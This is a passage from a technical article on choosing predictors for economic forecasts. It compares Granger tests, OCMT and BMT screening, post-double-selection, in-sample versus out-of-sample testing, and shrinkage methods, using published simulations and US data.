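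The shop's own advertising raises sales, but it usually coincides with a rival campaign that lowers them, and the two effects cancel. The shop's advertising is therefore a hidden signal, a predictor that looks worthless when tested alone, even though adding it to a regression that already includes the rival's advertising cuts the error variance by 16%.

Now add a third candidate, a count of the rival's newspaper advertisements, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the rival's total advertising and is otherwise random. It has no effect of its own, but its net effect is −0.6, because it stands in for the rival's advertising. This is a proxy signal. With 200 months of data, the typical t-statistics are:

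| Candidate | Tested alone | With the rival's advertising in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's advertising | −9.7 | – |
| Own advertising (hidden signal) | 0 | 6.1 |
| Newspaper count (proxy signal) | −7.2 | 0 |

A one-at-a-time screen keeps the newspaper count and drops the shop's own advertising. A stricter cutoff would not fix this, and a longer record would make the newspaper count look like an even better predictor.

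Proxy signals are more common than hidden signals. Economic datasets contain many possible proxies, such as several measures of the money supply or several indices of economic uncertainty. A signal is perfectly hidden only if coefficients and correlations cancel exactly. In *A One-Covariate at a Time, Multiple Testing Approach to Variable Selection*, Chudik, Kapetanios and Pesaran (2016) consider this less plausible than a useless series having a nonzero net effect. But partial cancelling is enough to make a useful predictor fail the test in a short record.

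As with a common driver, a proxy is worth keeping only if the forecaster has no data on the series it stands in for.

### Testing in rounds

Chudik, Kapetanios and Pesaran designed a method that keeps the simplicity of one-at-a-time tests but can recover hidden signals. They call it one covariate at a time, multiple testing (OCMT), and the journal *Econometrica* published it in 2018. It works as follows:

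1. Regress the target on a constant and one candidate, and compute the candidate's t-statistic. Do this separately for all n candidates.
2. Keep every candidate whose t-statistic exceeds a critical value in absolute size.
3. Test each remaining candidate again, one at a time, in a regression that includes all the candidates kept so far. Keep those that exceed a stricter critical value.
4. Repeat step 3 until a round adds nothing.
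5. Fit one ordinary regression on all the candidates kept.

The critical value is

$$c = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{p}{2n^{\delta}}\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a value of the standard normal distribution, p is the nominal significance level and δ sets how fast the hurdle rises with the number of candidates. With δ = 1 this is the Bonferroni cutoff expressed as a t-statistic. Chudik and colleagues mostly use p = 0.01, with δ = 1 in the first round and δ = 2 afterwards. For 100 candidates, the critical values are 3.9 and 4.9.

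In the advertising example with 200 months, the rival's advertising and the newspaper count pass in the first round. The shop's own advertising fails in that round but passes in the second, when its t-statistic rises to about 6. The final model contains all three series.

The rounds work because the useful predictors cannot all have a net effect of zero. If they did, their combined contribution to the target would be uncorrelated with each of them and therefore with itself, which is impossible unless the contribution is always zero. So at least one useful predictor is detectable in the first round, and including it makes others detectable. With k useful predictors, k rounds are enough in principle.

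An analyst can include chosen variables in every regression. If those variables are the target's own lags and the candidates are also lagged, the first round becomes a set of one-lag Granger tests with a stricter cutoff.

By the main theorem, the probability that the method keeps every useful predictor and no pure noise approaches one as the record and the list of candidates grow. The method may also keep proxies, but their coefficients in the final regression shrink towards zero, so they do little harm in a long record if there are not too many of them. The theorem requires δ to be above 1 in the first round and above 2 later, so the values used in the applications lie at the edge of the permitted range.

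### How OCMT performed in simulations

Chudik and colleagues compared OCMT with the Lasso, a regression that penalises the total absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many to exactly zero. Most of their artificial datasets had four useful predictors among 100, 200 or 300 candidates, and between 100 and 500 observations. Averaged over strong and weak relations, OCMT's root mean squared forecast error was lower than the Lasso's in every group of experiments, by 0.7% to 5.3%. False discoveries made up 43% to 81% of the series that the Lasso kept, compared with less than 1% for OCMT without proxies and 11% to 28% with them.

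OCMT did worse than the Lasso when records were short and relations were weak. In one experiment with 100 observations and 100 candidates, the useful predictors together explained 30% of the target's variance. OCMT found only 43% of them, compared with 87% for the Lasso, and its forecast errors were about 2% larger. With 300 observations, both methods found at least 99%, and OCMT's forecasts were slightly more accurate.

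OCMT also needed more observations to find hidden signals. When one of the four useful predictors among 100 candidates was hidden, OCMT found an average of 73% of the four with 100 observations and 99.7% with 300.

The share of proxies among the selected series rose from about 15% with 100 observations to 26% with 500, because a longer record makes any nonzero net effect easier to detect. But the proxies hardly affected the forecasts. With 500 observations, the forecast error was about 0.2% higher than that of a regression on the right predictors.

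*The Monte Carlo and Empirical Illustration Supplement* (Chudik, Kapetanios and Pesaran, 2016) shows that the method made far more false discoveries when the candidates were strongly autocorrelated. In one design, the coefficients shrink steadily from one candidate to the next, and only the first eleven candidates count as useful. With 300 strongly autocorrelated candidates and 100 observations, the method kept almost 18 series on average. Two thirds of these were false discoveries, compared with under 1% when the candidates had no autocorrelation. With the autocorrelated candidates, the method's forecast error was 53% above that of a regression on the right eleven.

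The simulated regressions omitted the target's own lags, so persistent candidate predictors produced the spurious relations that Granger, Hyung and Jeon had found. A Bonferroni cutoff does not help if the p-values are wrong.

### OCMT forecasts of US growth and inflation

Chudik and colleagues then forecast US output growth and the change in inflation one quarter ahead, using 109 quarterly series from 1960 to 2008. They selected predictors afresh in each rolling window of 120 quarters and produced 74 forecasts, starting in the third quarter of 1990. Each OCMT regression also included a few factors, which are weighted averages that summarise the common movement of all the series. Squaring the error ratios in the paper gives the relative MSFE against an AR benchmark with one lag:

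| Method | Growth, 1990–2008 | Growth, to mid-2007 | Inflation, 1990–2008 | Inflation, to mid-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR plus factors | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| OCMT plus factors | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Lasso | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Adaptive Lasso | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.22 |

The adaptive Lasso is a two-step version that penalises small initial estimates more heavily.

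OCMT beat the AR benchmark in three of the four columns, but so did the factors without any screening. Comparing the top two rows shows that the selected predictors barely improved the growth forecasts and made the inflation forecasts slightly worse. The differences among the best methods were generally not statistically significant.

Loosening the screen by raising p from 0.01 to 0.05 improved the relative MSFE for growth to 0.73 over the full period, but it made the inflation forecasts significantly worse than those from the AR model with factors. Few predictors of growth passed the screen consistently. At p = 0.01, industrial production of fuels passed most often, in 38% of the windows, while the previous quarter's growth passed in only 20%.

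### Adding one predictor per round

OCMT lets in proxies because it accepts every candidate that passes in a round. In the advertising example, the newspaper count enters together with the series it stands in for. Kapetanios, Sarafidis and Ventouri (2026) changed this step in *Model Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing*. Their method (BMT) adds only the candidate with the largest absolute t-statistic, then retests all the others with that candidate in the regression. It stops when no remaining candidate exceeds the critical value. The formula for the critical value is the same as before, except that n is now the number of candidates still outside the model.

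In the example, the rival's advertising enters first. The t-statistic then falls to around zero for the newspaper count and rises to 6.1 for the shop's own advertising, which enters next. The procedure then stops, with the two real predictors selected.

BMT never removes a series once it has entered, so it selects the wrong model if a proxy ranks first. A proxy can rank first when it combines several useful predictors, as a national index might combine two regional series. Suppose the regional series are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and have coefficients 1 and α. The index also has variance 1 and equals ρ times their sum plus noise. Its covariance with the target is ρ(1 + α), compared with 1 for the stronger regional series.

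With ρ = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the index scores 0.72, so the regional series enters first and BMT selects the right model if the record is long enough. With α = 0.9, the index scores 1.14, enters first and stays in the model. Under the paper's assumptions about its penalty, the Lasso fails to select the exact model in both cases, because here it can succeed only if 2ρ is at most 1, regardless of α.

Kapetanios and colleagues also describe versions that retest the predictors already in the model and can remove a proxy that was selected early. They kept the simpler method as their main one because retesting may delete a weak but genuine predictor when the data record is short.

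### BMT in simulations

Kapetanios and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 108 designs, varying the length of the record and the correlations among the series. The 100 to 300 candidates included four useful predictors and four designated proxies. The series were autocorrelated, and the target depended on its own previous value, which was always kept in the model. BMT selected exactly the right set of predictors in 88.9% of datasets in the median design. The corresponding medians were 37.3% for the Lasso with a cautious penalty, 0.7% for the Lasso with the penalty that minimised its cross-validation error, and zero for OCMT.

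These designs were particularly hard for OCMT because, in two thirds of them, a common factor affected every candidate and made nearly all the candidates proxies. A version of OCMT that allows for common factors reached 22%. The adaptive Lasso with a cautious penalty reached 84.2%, and it had a higher median than BMT in the designs with 300 observations.

Finding the right predictors did not reliably improve the forecasts. BMT, the adaptive Lasso and two other penalised regressions had similar forecast errors, and their ranking varied across designs. A close proxy can often forecast nearly as well as the real predictor, but it is a poor substitute for anyone who wants to interpret the coefficients.

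### BMT forecasts of emissions and inflation

Kapetanios and colleagues applied both methods to US industrial air emissions, with 31 annual observations and 245 candidate economic series. Besides four compulsory variables, BMT selected one series, Midwest home building permits. OCMT selected the same series and nine others. Eight of those nine were housing measures whose correlation with the Midwest permits was above 0.91 in absolute value, after allowing for the compulsory variables. BMT's root mean squared error over the last four years was 0.037, compared with 0.093 for OCMT. But they selected the predictors on the full sample, including those four years. This breaks Stock and Watson's rule that selection must use only earlier data, so the errors are weak evidence of how well either method would forecast live.

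The inflation application followed the rule by repeating the selection before each of 36 forecasts. BMT chose two of the 200 candidate predictors on average. For the change in inflation one quarter ahead, its MSFE relative to a benchmark with four autoregressive lags was 0.71, compared with 0.82 for OCMT and 0.87 for the better of two versions of the plain Lasso. For the quarterly change four quarters ahead, BMT did about 12% worse than the benchmark.

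Those selections did not condition on the target's own past, as a Granger test would. Kapetanios and colleagues repeated the exercise with past changes in inflation as compulsory predictors. The one-quarter-ahead results, here relative to a forecast of no change in inflation, varied widely:

| Past inflation changes included | BMT | OCMT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| One | 0.57 | 0.64 |
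| Two | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Four | 1.20 | 1.10 |

BMT reduced the squared error by 43% with one lag but increased it by 23% with two. The forecaster could not have known in advance which lag length would work. BMT's advantage for inflation is weak evidence because it comes from only 36 forecasts and is so sensitive to one routine choice.

### Testing one candidate in a large VAR

OCMT and BMT build a forecasting model. An analyst may instead want a valid p-value for one candidate predictor, given everything else in a large dataset. The joint Granger test provides this for small systems, but a large VAR has too many coefficients to estimate. Using the Lasso to choose which other series to include and then running the usual test often gives an unreliable p-value.

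Suppose a driver z affects the target with a coefficient of 0.3, and the candidate x has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with z. All three series and the error have a variance close to 1, and there are 100 observations. With x already in the regression, z has a typical t-statistic of only 1.3, so the Lasso will probably drop it. Without z, the t-statistic of x is about 2.7, so x passes the test at the 1% level even though it has no effect.

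Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2019), in *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs*, adapted a remedy called post-double-selection. The analyst runs one Lasso to find the series that predict the target and one for each lag of the candidate to find the series related to that lag. The test regression then includes every series that any of these Lassos selected. In the example, the Lasso for x easily selects z because the two are closely related. With z in the regression, x adds no predictive information and passes the test only in the usual 5% of cases.

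The series that matter most are those related to both the target and the candidate. If one Lasso misses such a series, it does little harm as long as another selects it. The Lassos only have to remove the influence of the other series well enough for the test to be accurate, even if they don't identify the true predictors. In simulations, Hecq and colleagues found that the test performed well even when many series had some effect. When they applied it to the volatility of 30 financial stocks, the links between stocks were clearer in the large VAR than in small ones.

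The test helps a forecaster avoid selecting a predictor that is only a proxy for another series in the dataset. A forecaster who runs it on 500 candidates still needs to correct for running 500 tests. Two near-duplicate predictors, such as readings from neighbouring weather stations, can also both fail because each adds little once the other is included.

### Predictors that work through another series

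A candidate can fail a joint Granger test and still improve forecasts further ahead. Suppose the oil price affects freight costs a month later, and freight costs affect retail prices a month after that:

$$\text{freight}_{t+1} = 0.8\,\text{oil}_t + \dots, \qquad \text{retail}_{t+1} = 0.5\,\text{freight}_t + \dots$$

Given current freight costs, the oil price adds nothing to a forecast of next month's retail prices, so it fails the joint test. But it helps predict next month's freight costs, so it enters the two-month forecast of retail prices with a coefficient of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A forecaster who dropped the oil price would lose that information about retail prices two months ahead.

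Jarociński and Maćkowiak (2013), in *Granger-Causal-Priority and Choice of Variables in Vector Autoregressions*, use a stricter condition for leaving a series out. The target is Granger-causally prior to a candidate if the analyst can split all the series into two groups, one containing the target and the other containing the candidate, so that no series in the candidate's group Granger-causes any series in the target's group. The analyst can then drop the candidate's whole group without changing the target's forecast at any horizon.

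In the oil example no such split exists, so oil stays in the model. If freight costs are in the target's group, oil predicts them, and if they are in oil's group, they predict retail prices. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some series that fail it would also be harmless to drop. Jarociński and Maćkowiak recommend keeping them because the exact condition is too complicated to test easily.

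Their method calculates the probability of Granger causal priority from the data. Each way of splitting the series implies a restricted VAR, and a formula measures the strength of the evidence for it relative to the unrestricted VAR. The probability is the sum of the results for all the splits that separate the candidate from the target. The number of splits doubles with each extra series. With output, prices and the short-term interest rate as targets, they examined 38 variables each for the United States and the euro area. In both, the series most likely to belong in the model were business and consumer surveys, changes in inventories, interest rates on government and private debt, and the oil price.

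Forecasters can also detect indirect effects by testing at the horizon they want to forecast. A regression of retail prices two months ahead on current values would give oil its coefficient of 0.4, even with current freight costs included. A pairwise test with two lags could also detect oil's effect, because it omits freight costs and the second lag of oil carries part of their information.

### What the guarantees assume

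All these results assume that the relations between the series stay the same throughout the record. Theorems about finding the right predictors apply to the next forecast only if those relations continue to hold, and in economic data they often do not. None of the tests can distinguish a steady predictor from one that was very strong in the first half of the record and worthless in the second.

The guarantees for OCMT, BMT and post-double-selection also concern very long records. For BMT, a useful predictor's coefficient must be large compared with √(ln n / T), where n is the number of candidates and T the number of observations. This threshold rises slowly as n grows. At p = 0.05, increasing the number of candidates from 500 to 500,000 raises the Bonferroni critical value only from 3.9 to 5.3.

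The number of observations is the tighter limit. A predictor that explains 5% of the target's remaining variance needs about 150 observations for an 80% chance of passing a single test at the 5% significance level. With the Bonferroni cutoff for 500 candidates, it needs about 425 observations for the same chance, which is more than a century of quarterly data.

Each guarantee has further conditions:

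| Method | What it guarantees | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OCMT | Finds all useful predictors and no pure noise, but may keep proxies | Few useful predictors; candidates independent of the errors in every period; noise series unrelated to the useful ones |
| BMT | Finds exactly the useful predictors | All useful predictors are on the list; at every step a remaining useful predictor outranks every proxy; noise series unrelated to useful predictors and proxies |
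| Post-double-selection | A Granger test with the right false positive rate in a large VAR | Stationary series; a small number of series captures most of the dynamics; few lags |
| Granger causal priority | Dropping the series leaves forecasts unchanged at all horizons | A VAR describes all the series; the calculated probability also depends on normal errors and on prior beliefs about the coefficients |

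OCMT requires predictors to be independent of the errors in every period, which is awkward for forecasting. The target's own lags violate this condition because they contain past errors, and so does any candidate that responds to the target. Chudik and colleagues named persistent predictors and predictors affected by past errors as important extensions for economic use. BMT's theory allows the target's own lags as compulsory predictors because it requires only that current errors be unpredictable from current and past data.

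The condition on noise series fails when a business cycle or another common factor affects every candidate predictor. An analyst can include estimates of the factors in every regression, as Chudik and colleagues did in their US forecasts, but their proofs cover only factors the analyst can observe directly.

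## Theory of significance and forecast accuracy

A predictor that passes the Granger test because it has real predictive content can still make forecasts worse. Paye (2012), in *‘Déjà vol’*, a study of stock-market volatility, describes a trade-off between bias and variance. Leaving out a variable that Granger-causes the target biases the forecast, while including it adds noise from estimating its coefficient. When the effect is small and the record is short, the noise increases forecast error more than the bias would.

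### When a real predictor is worth including

Suppose a stationary candidate x, with mean zero and variance σₓ², affects the target one period later:

$$y_{t+1} = \beta x_t + e_{t+1}$$

The error e has variance σ², which no forecast can avoid. The forecaster estimates β from T observations and gets b. Using b instead of β adds (β − b)xₜ to the forecast error. The variance of b is about σ²/(Tσₓ²), so the added squared error is on average

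$$\text{cost of including} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{T\sigma_x^2}\times\sigma_x^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

Leaving x out adds βxₜ to the forecast error instead, at an average cost of β²σₓ². To compare the two costs, let δ be the square of the expected t-statistic, which is β divided by its standard error:

$$\delta = \frac{T\beta^2\sigma_x^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{cost of omitting} = \beta^2\sigma_x^2 = \frac{\delta\sigma^2}{T}$$

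Including the predictor improves forecast accuracy when δ is greater than 1. This requires the predictor to explain about 1% of the target's variance with 100 observations, and about 0.25% with 400.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, derive nearly the same threshold, T/(T + 2), for a regression that already contains another predictor. With 50 observations, it is 0.96. If the two predictors have a correlation of ρ, δ is multiplied by 1 − ρ², but the threshold stays the same. A predictor that nearly duplicates one already in the model therefore needs many more observations to be worth adding.

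A candidate with L lags has L coefficients to estimate, which adds about Lσ²/T to the expected squared forecast error. Here δ measures the joint contribution of all the lags, and including the candidate improves expected accuracy only if δ exceeds L.

### What a significance test costs the forecast

A 5% test keeps a predictor only if its t-statistic is beyond ±1.96, almost twice the break-even value. The t-statistic in any one sample varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1. A predictor with δ = 1 therefore passes 17% of the time and one with δ = 4 passes 52% of the time. With δ = 4, omitting the predictor adds four times as much to the mean squared forecast error as estimating its coefficient does, yet the test drops it in almost half of all samples.

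The Akaike criterion (AIC) keeps an extra coefficient if t² exceeds about 2, which is equivalent to a test at the 16% level and so less strict than the usual 5% test. Castle and colleagues explain that this suits forecasting because t² averages δ + 1, so a predictor at the break-even point has an average t² of 2. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) requires t² to exceed the natural logarithm of the number of observations, T. With T = 100, this is equivalent to a test at about the 3% level, which is stricter than the usual test.

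The table compares the average cost of each rule for a single predictor, in units of σ²/T. Always including the predictor costs 1.

| δ | Kept by 5% test | Kept by AIC | Cost of always omitting | Cost with 5% test | Cost with AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 16% | 0 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 17% | 35% | 1 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 52% | 72% | 4 | 2.44 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 85% | 94% | 9 | 1.95 | 1.27 |
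| 16 | 98% | 99.5% | 16 | 1.21 | 1.04 |

At δ = 1, including the predictor and omitting it both give a loss of 1, while testing first gives a larger loss. A weak predictor passes the test mostly in samples where chance has exaggerated its estimated coefficient, so the forecaster tends to include it when the estimate is worst.

These effects are small for a single predictor. With 50 observations, Castle and colleagues calculate that a 5% test lowers the MSFE by at most 1.8% compared with always including the predictor, and raises it by at most about 3%. Their formula leaves out the exaggeration of coefficients that pass the test, and allowing for it reduces the maximum gain to about 1.4%. Stricter tests can do more damage. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* calculates that a test at the 0.1% level, the level used in a Bonferroni correction for 50 candidates, raises the MSFE by about 9% when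 δ = 9.

In a Granger test with several lags, the AIC keeps a candidate if F is greater than about 2. This corresponds to a significance level of 14% with two lags, 9% with four and 2% with twelve. A 5% test is stricter than the AIC for short lag lengths but looser for twelve monthly lags. In the ice-cream example, the price of sugar had an F of 1.89 with two lags, so it would also narrowly fail under the AIC.

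The best cutoff for a long list of candidates depends on how many are useful and how strong the useful ones are. The next table uses the earlier example of 500 candidates. The weak useful predictors have a 60% chance of passing a 5% test, as before, and the strong ones have an expected t-statistic of 5. The figures show the total added mean squared forecast error in units of σ²/T, assuming that the candidates are uncorrelated and that there are many more observations than candidates.

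| Rule | 20 weak useful predictors | 200 weak useful predictors | 20 strong useful predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep none | 98 | 980 | 500 |
| Bonferroni | 98 | 977 | 80 |
| 5% test | 183 | 576 | 154 |
| AIC | 307 | 491 | 295 |
| Keep all | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Screening helps a lot when there are a few strong predictors among many useless ones. When the useful predictors are few and weak, a 5% screen makes the forecast worse than using no candidates at all. With 200 weak predictors, selecting by AIC does only slightly better than keeping every candidate.

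Castle and colleagues found that the break-even rule still applied when a predictor's average level shifted, which supports looser significance cutoffs than usual. They added that keeping irrelevant variables can worsen forecasts if those variables shift.

### The case for out-of-sample tests

Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee preferred out-of-sample tests partly because researchers try many models and keep those that fit, so the final model fits the sample better than it forecasts.

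Chao, Corradi and Swanson (2000), in *An Out of Sample Test for Granger Causality*, developed a test of this kind. A standard way to compare two forecasts is the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference in their losses is zero. It runs into trouble here because one model contains the other. If the candidate is useless, the two models have the same errors once their coefficients are known, so the usual normal distribution does not apply. Chao and colleagues instead use only the forecasts from the smaller model. With P out-of-sample forecasts and one lag of the candidate, their statistic is

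$$m_P = \frac{1}{\sqrt{P}}\sum_t \hat{e}_{t+1}\,x_t$$

where ê is the smaller model's forecast error. If x has something to add, it should help to predict those errors, and the sum will tend to be far from zero. The test then scales the statistic to allow for the estimation of the smaller model's coefficients.

They used the test to examine whether the money stock helps to predict output, an old question in economics. Their monthly US data covered industrial production, money, consumer prices and a short-term interest rate from 1961 to 1997. For each forecast they used the figures available at the time, before later revisions. They estimated the models 212 times, adding a month of data each time, and the in-sample test indicated that money Granger-caused output in 94.8% of the samples. These samples overlap heavily, so the results are not independent.

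The out-of-sample MSFE of the model with money was 0.996 times that of the model without it. This tiny gain depended on one month in which the smaller model had a large forecast error. The smaller model was more accurate in most months, and the new test found no predictive content in money.

Chao and colleagues also simulated predictors with very small effects. In the five weakest designs, the out-of-sample test detected the predictor less than half the time, even with 1,000 observations and half of them held back for forecasting. The in-sample F test, at the same 10% level, detected it at least 88% of the time in four of the five designs. Chao and colleagues doubted that a forecaster would want to include such weak predictors, so they did not see the lower detection rate as a clear defect.

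The break-even rule, however, suggests that including the predictor would reduce the MSFE in those four designs, where δ is about 8 or more with 1,000 observations, although only by about 1% to 3%. Their statistic never uses an estimate of the candidate's coefficient, so it does not measure how much forecast error estimating that coefficient would add. It uses out-of-sample errors, but it tests whether the predictor has predictive content, not whether including it improves the forecast.

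### Inoue and Kilian's reply

In *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, Inoue and Kilian (2002) reject the view that in-sample tests are less trustworthy than out-of-sample tests. They call a test unreliable if, when there is no predictability, it finds some more often than its significance level allows. The F test accounts for the improvement in fit from adding useless variables, and with correct critical values both kinds of test have the right false positive rate in large samples.

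Searching over predictors raises the false-positive rate of both in-sample and out-of-sample tests above its nominal level. The problem is well known for in-sample p-values, but it also affects out-of-sample comparisons, because a researcher who runs ten can report only the best. It can also arise without deliberate selection, as when ten researchers each try one predictor and journals publish only the significant results. Both kinds of test therefore need critical values for the best of all the results obtained, including unpublished ones.

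If both tests have the right false positive rate, the better test detects more real predictors. Inoue and Kilian compared them using a target that depends on a constant, one predictor and random noise. The predictor was an AR(1) series with φ = 0.9, and its coefficient in the target equation shrank in proportion to 1/√T, which keeps δ fixed as the record grows. They used between 30% and 70% of the record for the initial estimation. They simulated the tests' large-sample distributions 20,000 times and compared detection rates at the 10% level.

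Their out-of-sample tests included comparisons of squared errors and encompassing tests, which check whether the larger model's forecasts contain information that the smaller model's forecasts lack. They ran each type both with the model estimated once and with it re-estimated every period. The in-sample F test detected the predictor more often than any of these, for every effect size and sample split. An in-sample t-test detected it even more often when the researcher knew the sign of the effect in advance. For example, if δ = 4, a one-sided 5% test detects the predictor 64% of the time, compared with 52% for a two-sided test.

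They then added a useless second predictor, took the better result and adjusted the critical values for the search. The one-sided t-test still beat every out-of-sample test. The F test beat the tests that estimated the model only once, but some tests that re-estimated it did better than the F test for certain effect sizes and splits.

The loss of power from splitting a sample can be large. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, calculated how much better one set of forecasts must be for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and are uncorrelated over time, the worse model's MSFE must be at least 1.41 times the better one's with 20 forecasts, 1.27 times with 40 and 1.18 times with 80. A 20% reduction in MSFE is a ratio of 1.25, so 40 forecasts are not quite enough to establish it even in this favourable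 case. Ashley concluded that, with more typical errors, establishing a 20% reduction usually takes over 100 forecasts.

With just over 30 observations, an in-sample test would have an 80% chance of detecting a predictor that cuts the error variance by 20%. Ashley's calculation requires more forecasts than this partly because it treats the forecasts as coming from any two models. Tests designed for the case where one model contains the other need fewer.

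Inoue and Kilian concluded that researchers have probably rejected many good predictors because of weak out-of-sample results, although they also discuss changing predictive relations as a possible cause of those results. Their comparison assumes stationary predictors and large samples. They distinguish testing whether a predictive relation exists from choosing the better forecasting model, since a misspecified model may be preferable for forecasting. Their results therefore support using the F test to detect predictive content, but do not show that a forecaster should include every predictor that passes it.

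The argument about searching applies only to a forecaster who sees the out-of-sample results, changes the predictors and tries again. If the forecaster instead selects predictors on early data, tests the final model once on later data and accepts the result, the test is valid however many candidates were considered. Testing on data that did not exist when the forecaster chose the predictors gives the clearest protection against this kind of search.

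### Testing for content and testing for accuracy

Out-of-sample tests also differ in whether they test for predictive content or forecast accuracy. Adding a useless predictor to a model estimated on 100 observations raises its expected MSFE by about 1%, so a relative MSFE of 1.00 is slightly better than a useless predictor should achieve. The Clark–West test adjusts for this increase, which comes from estimation noise, to test whether the predictor has content. The Giacomini–White test makes no such adjustment because it tests whether the forecasts, as actually estimated, are more accurate.

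Paye used both tests on forecasts of US stock-market volatility. In-sample, several variables Granger-caused volatility, including the extra interest that risky borrowers pay and the ratio of investment to capital. Essentially the same variables passed the Clark–West test. But by the Giacomini–White test, none of the predictors significantly improved the forecasts when added alone. A model with all the predictors often passed the Clark–West test despite forecasting poorly, because it still did better than would be expected of a model with that many useless predictors.

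A forecaster might therefore require a candidate to pass a significance test of forecast accuracy. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, examined whether this helps. They simulated series of 50 and 100 observations and chose between an AR(1) model and a slightly larger model that also uses the previous random shock. One strategy was to choose the model with the lower MSFE over the second half of the series. The others accepted the larger model only if it also passed a significance test at the 5% level.

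Choosing the model with the lower MSFE was equivalent to a test at roughly the 20% level. Adding a significance test helped when the smaller model was correct or nearly so, but it made forecasts worse over a sizable range of other cases. With 100 observations, the range in which the test helped was much smaller. The Giacomini–White test was one of the least successful additions because it almost always chose the smaller model. The AIC did about as well as the best strategies and was much easier to compute. The experiment involved two models of a single series, so it shows how requiring significance can worsen forecasts, but not how well any rule would screen a long list of candidates.

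### Cross-sample validation for short records

Holding back data is hardest with short records. Ashley and Tsang (2014), in *Credible Granger-Causality Inference with Modest Sample Lengths*, propose a compromise that uses every observation for both estimation and testing, but never predicts an observation with coefficients estimated from it. It works as follows:

1. Split the record at some date. Estimate the models with and without the candidate on the first part, and use them to predict the second part.
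2. Estimate both models again on the second part, and use them to predict the first part.
3. Add up each model's squared errors over the whole record and compute an F statistic from the two totals.
4. Repeat this for every possible split that leaves enough data on each side to estimate the models.
5. Take the third quartile of all the F statistics, the value that a quarter of them exceed.
6. Compare it with the third quartiles from many artificial records in which the candidate has no effect. The analyst builds these by resampling the model's errors, a method called bootstrapping.

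They chose the third quartile because it detected more real predictors than the median or the maximum. In their simulations, the target depended on its own past and three other series, one of which was the predictor under test. The detection rates at the 5% level were:

| Test | 30 observations | 60 observations | 120 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample F test | 77% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Cross-sample validation | 43% | 73% | 98% |
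| Out-of-sample test, last sixth of the record held back | 26% | 50% | 83% |

The F test's power advantage at 30 observations is slightly exaggerated, because its false positive rate was 7% instead of 5%. Even so, cross-sample validation lost a lot of power in the shortest records, where forecasters would most need it.

Ashley and Tsang then retested seven links between exchange rates and economic variables that an earlier study had found with in-sample tests. The data covered 88 to 106 quarters. With cross-sample validation, two links were significant at the 5% level, three had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, and two had p-values above 0.2. The results of the ordinary out-of-sample test depended heavily on how much data they held back. For the link between German inflation and the exchange rate, the p-value was 0.02 with 20 quarters held back and 0.77 with 40.

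Ashley and Tsang describe the two links with the highest p-values as artefacts of in-sample testing. This conclusion is too strong, because out-of-sample tests have less power and so also miss more real relations. They consider out-of-sample results more credible because these produce fewer false findings in practice, but without knowing which relations are real, it is hard to tell fewer false findings from fewer findings overall. Cross-sample validation also doesn't correct for choosing a candidate predictor by searching the whole record, because both parts of every split have already influenced the choice.

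### Shrinking coefficients instead of dropping predictors

With a cutoff of 1.96, a predictor with a t-statistic of 1.95 gets no weight and one with 1.97 gets its full estimated coefficient, although the evidence for them is almost the same. The alternative is to keep all the predictors and shrink each coefficient more the weaker the evidence for it.

Stock and Watson, in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (2012), showed that testing and several of its rivals are versions of the same procedure. If the predictors are uncorrelated with each other, the forecasts from all these methods take approximately the form

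$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = \sum_i \psi(t_i)\,b_i\,x_{i,T}$$

where bᵢ is the ordinary estimate of the coefficient and ψ is a weight, normally between 0 and 1, that depends on the t-statistic. The methods differ only in ψ. For a significance test, which Stock and Watson call a pretest, ψ is 0 below the cutoff and 1 above it.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, smooths this step. The forecaster resamples the data many times, runs the test on each sample and averages the resulting forecasts. A predictor near the cutoff passes in some samples and fails in others, so on average it gets part of its coefficient. With a cutoff of c, the weight is

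$$\psi(t) = 1 - \Phi(t+c) + \Phi(t-c) + \frac{\phi(t-c)-\phi(t+c)}{t}$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density.

Bayesian model averaging starts from a prior probability that each predictor has content, together with a prior distribution for the size of its effect. The weight is close to the probability that the predictor has content, given its t-statistic. In the table, the effects of useful predictors are such that their expected t-statistics have a standard deviation of 3 around zero:

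| t-statistic | 5% test | Bagging, 5% test | Averaging, half of candidates useful | Averaging, 4% of candidates useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A predictor with a t-statistic of 2 should keep more than half of its estimated coefficient if half the candidates are useful, but almost none of it if only 20 in 500 are. Averaging therefore adjusts for the number of candidates without a sharp cutoff, though it requires a reasonable guess at the share that are useful, or an estimate of that share from the data.

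Stock and Watson compared the methods on 143 quarterly US series, forecasting from 1985 to 2008. Because candidate series are usually correlated, they first converted the series into 50 uncorrelated principal components, which are weighted averages of the series. They chose the cutoffs and other settings from earlier data. The benchmark used only the first five components, without testing or shrinkage. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the median MSFE relative to this benchmark was 1.10 for the pretest, 1.04 for bagging and 1.03 for model averaging. Keeping all 50 components at full weight gave 1.23.

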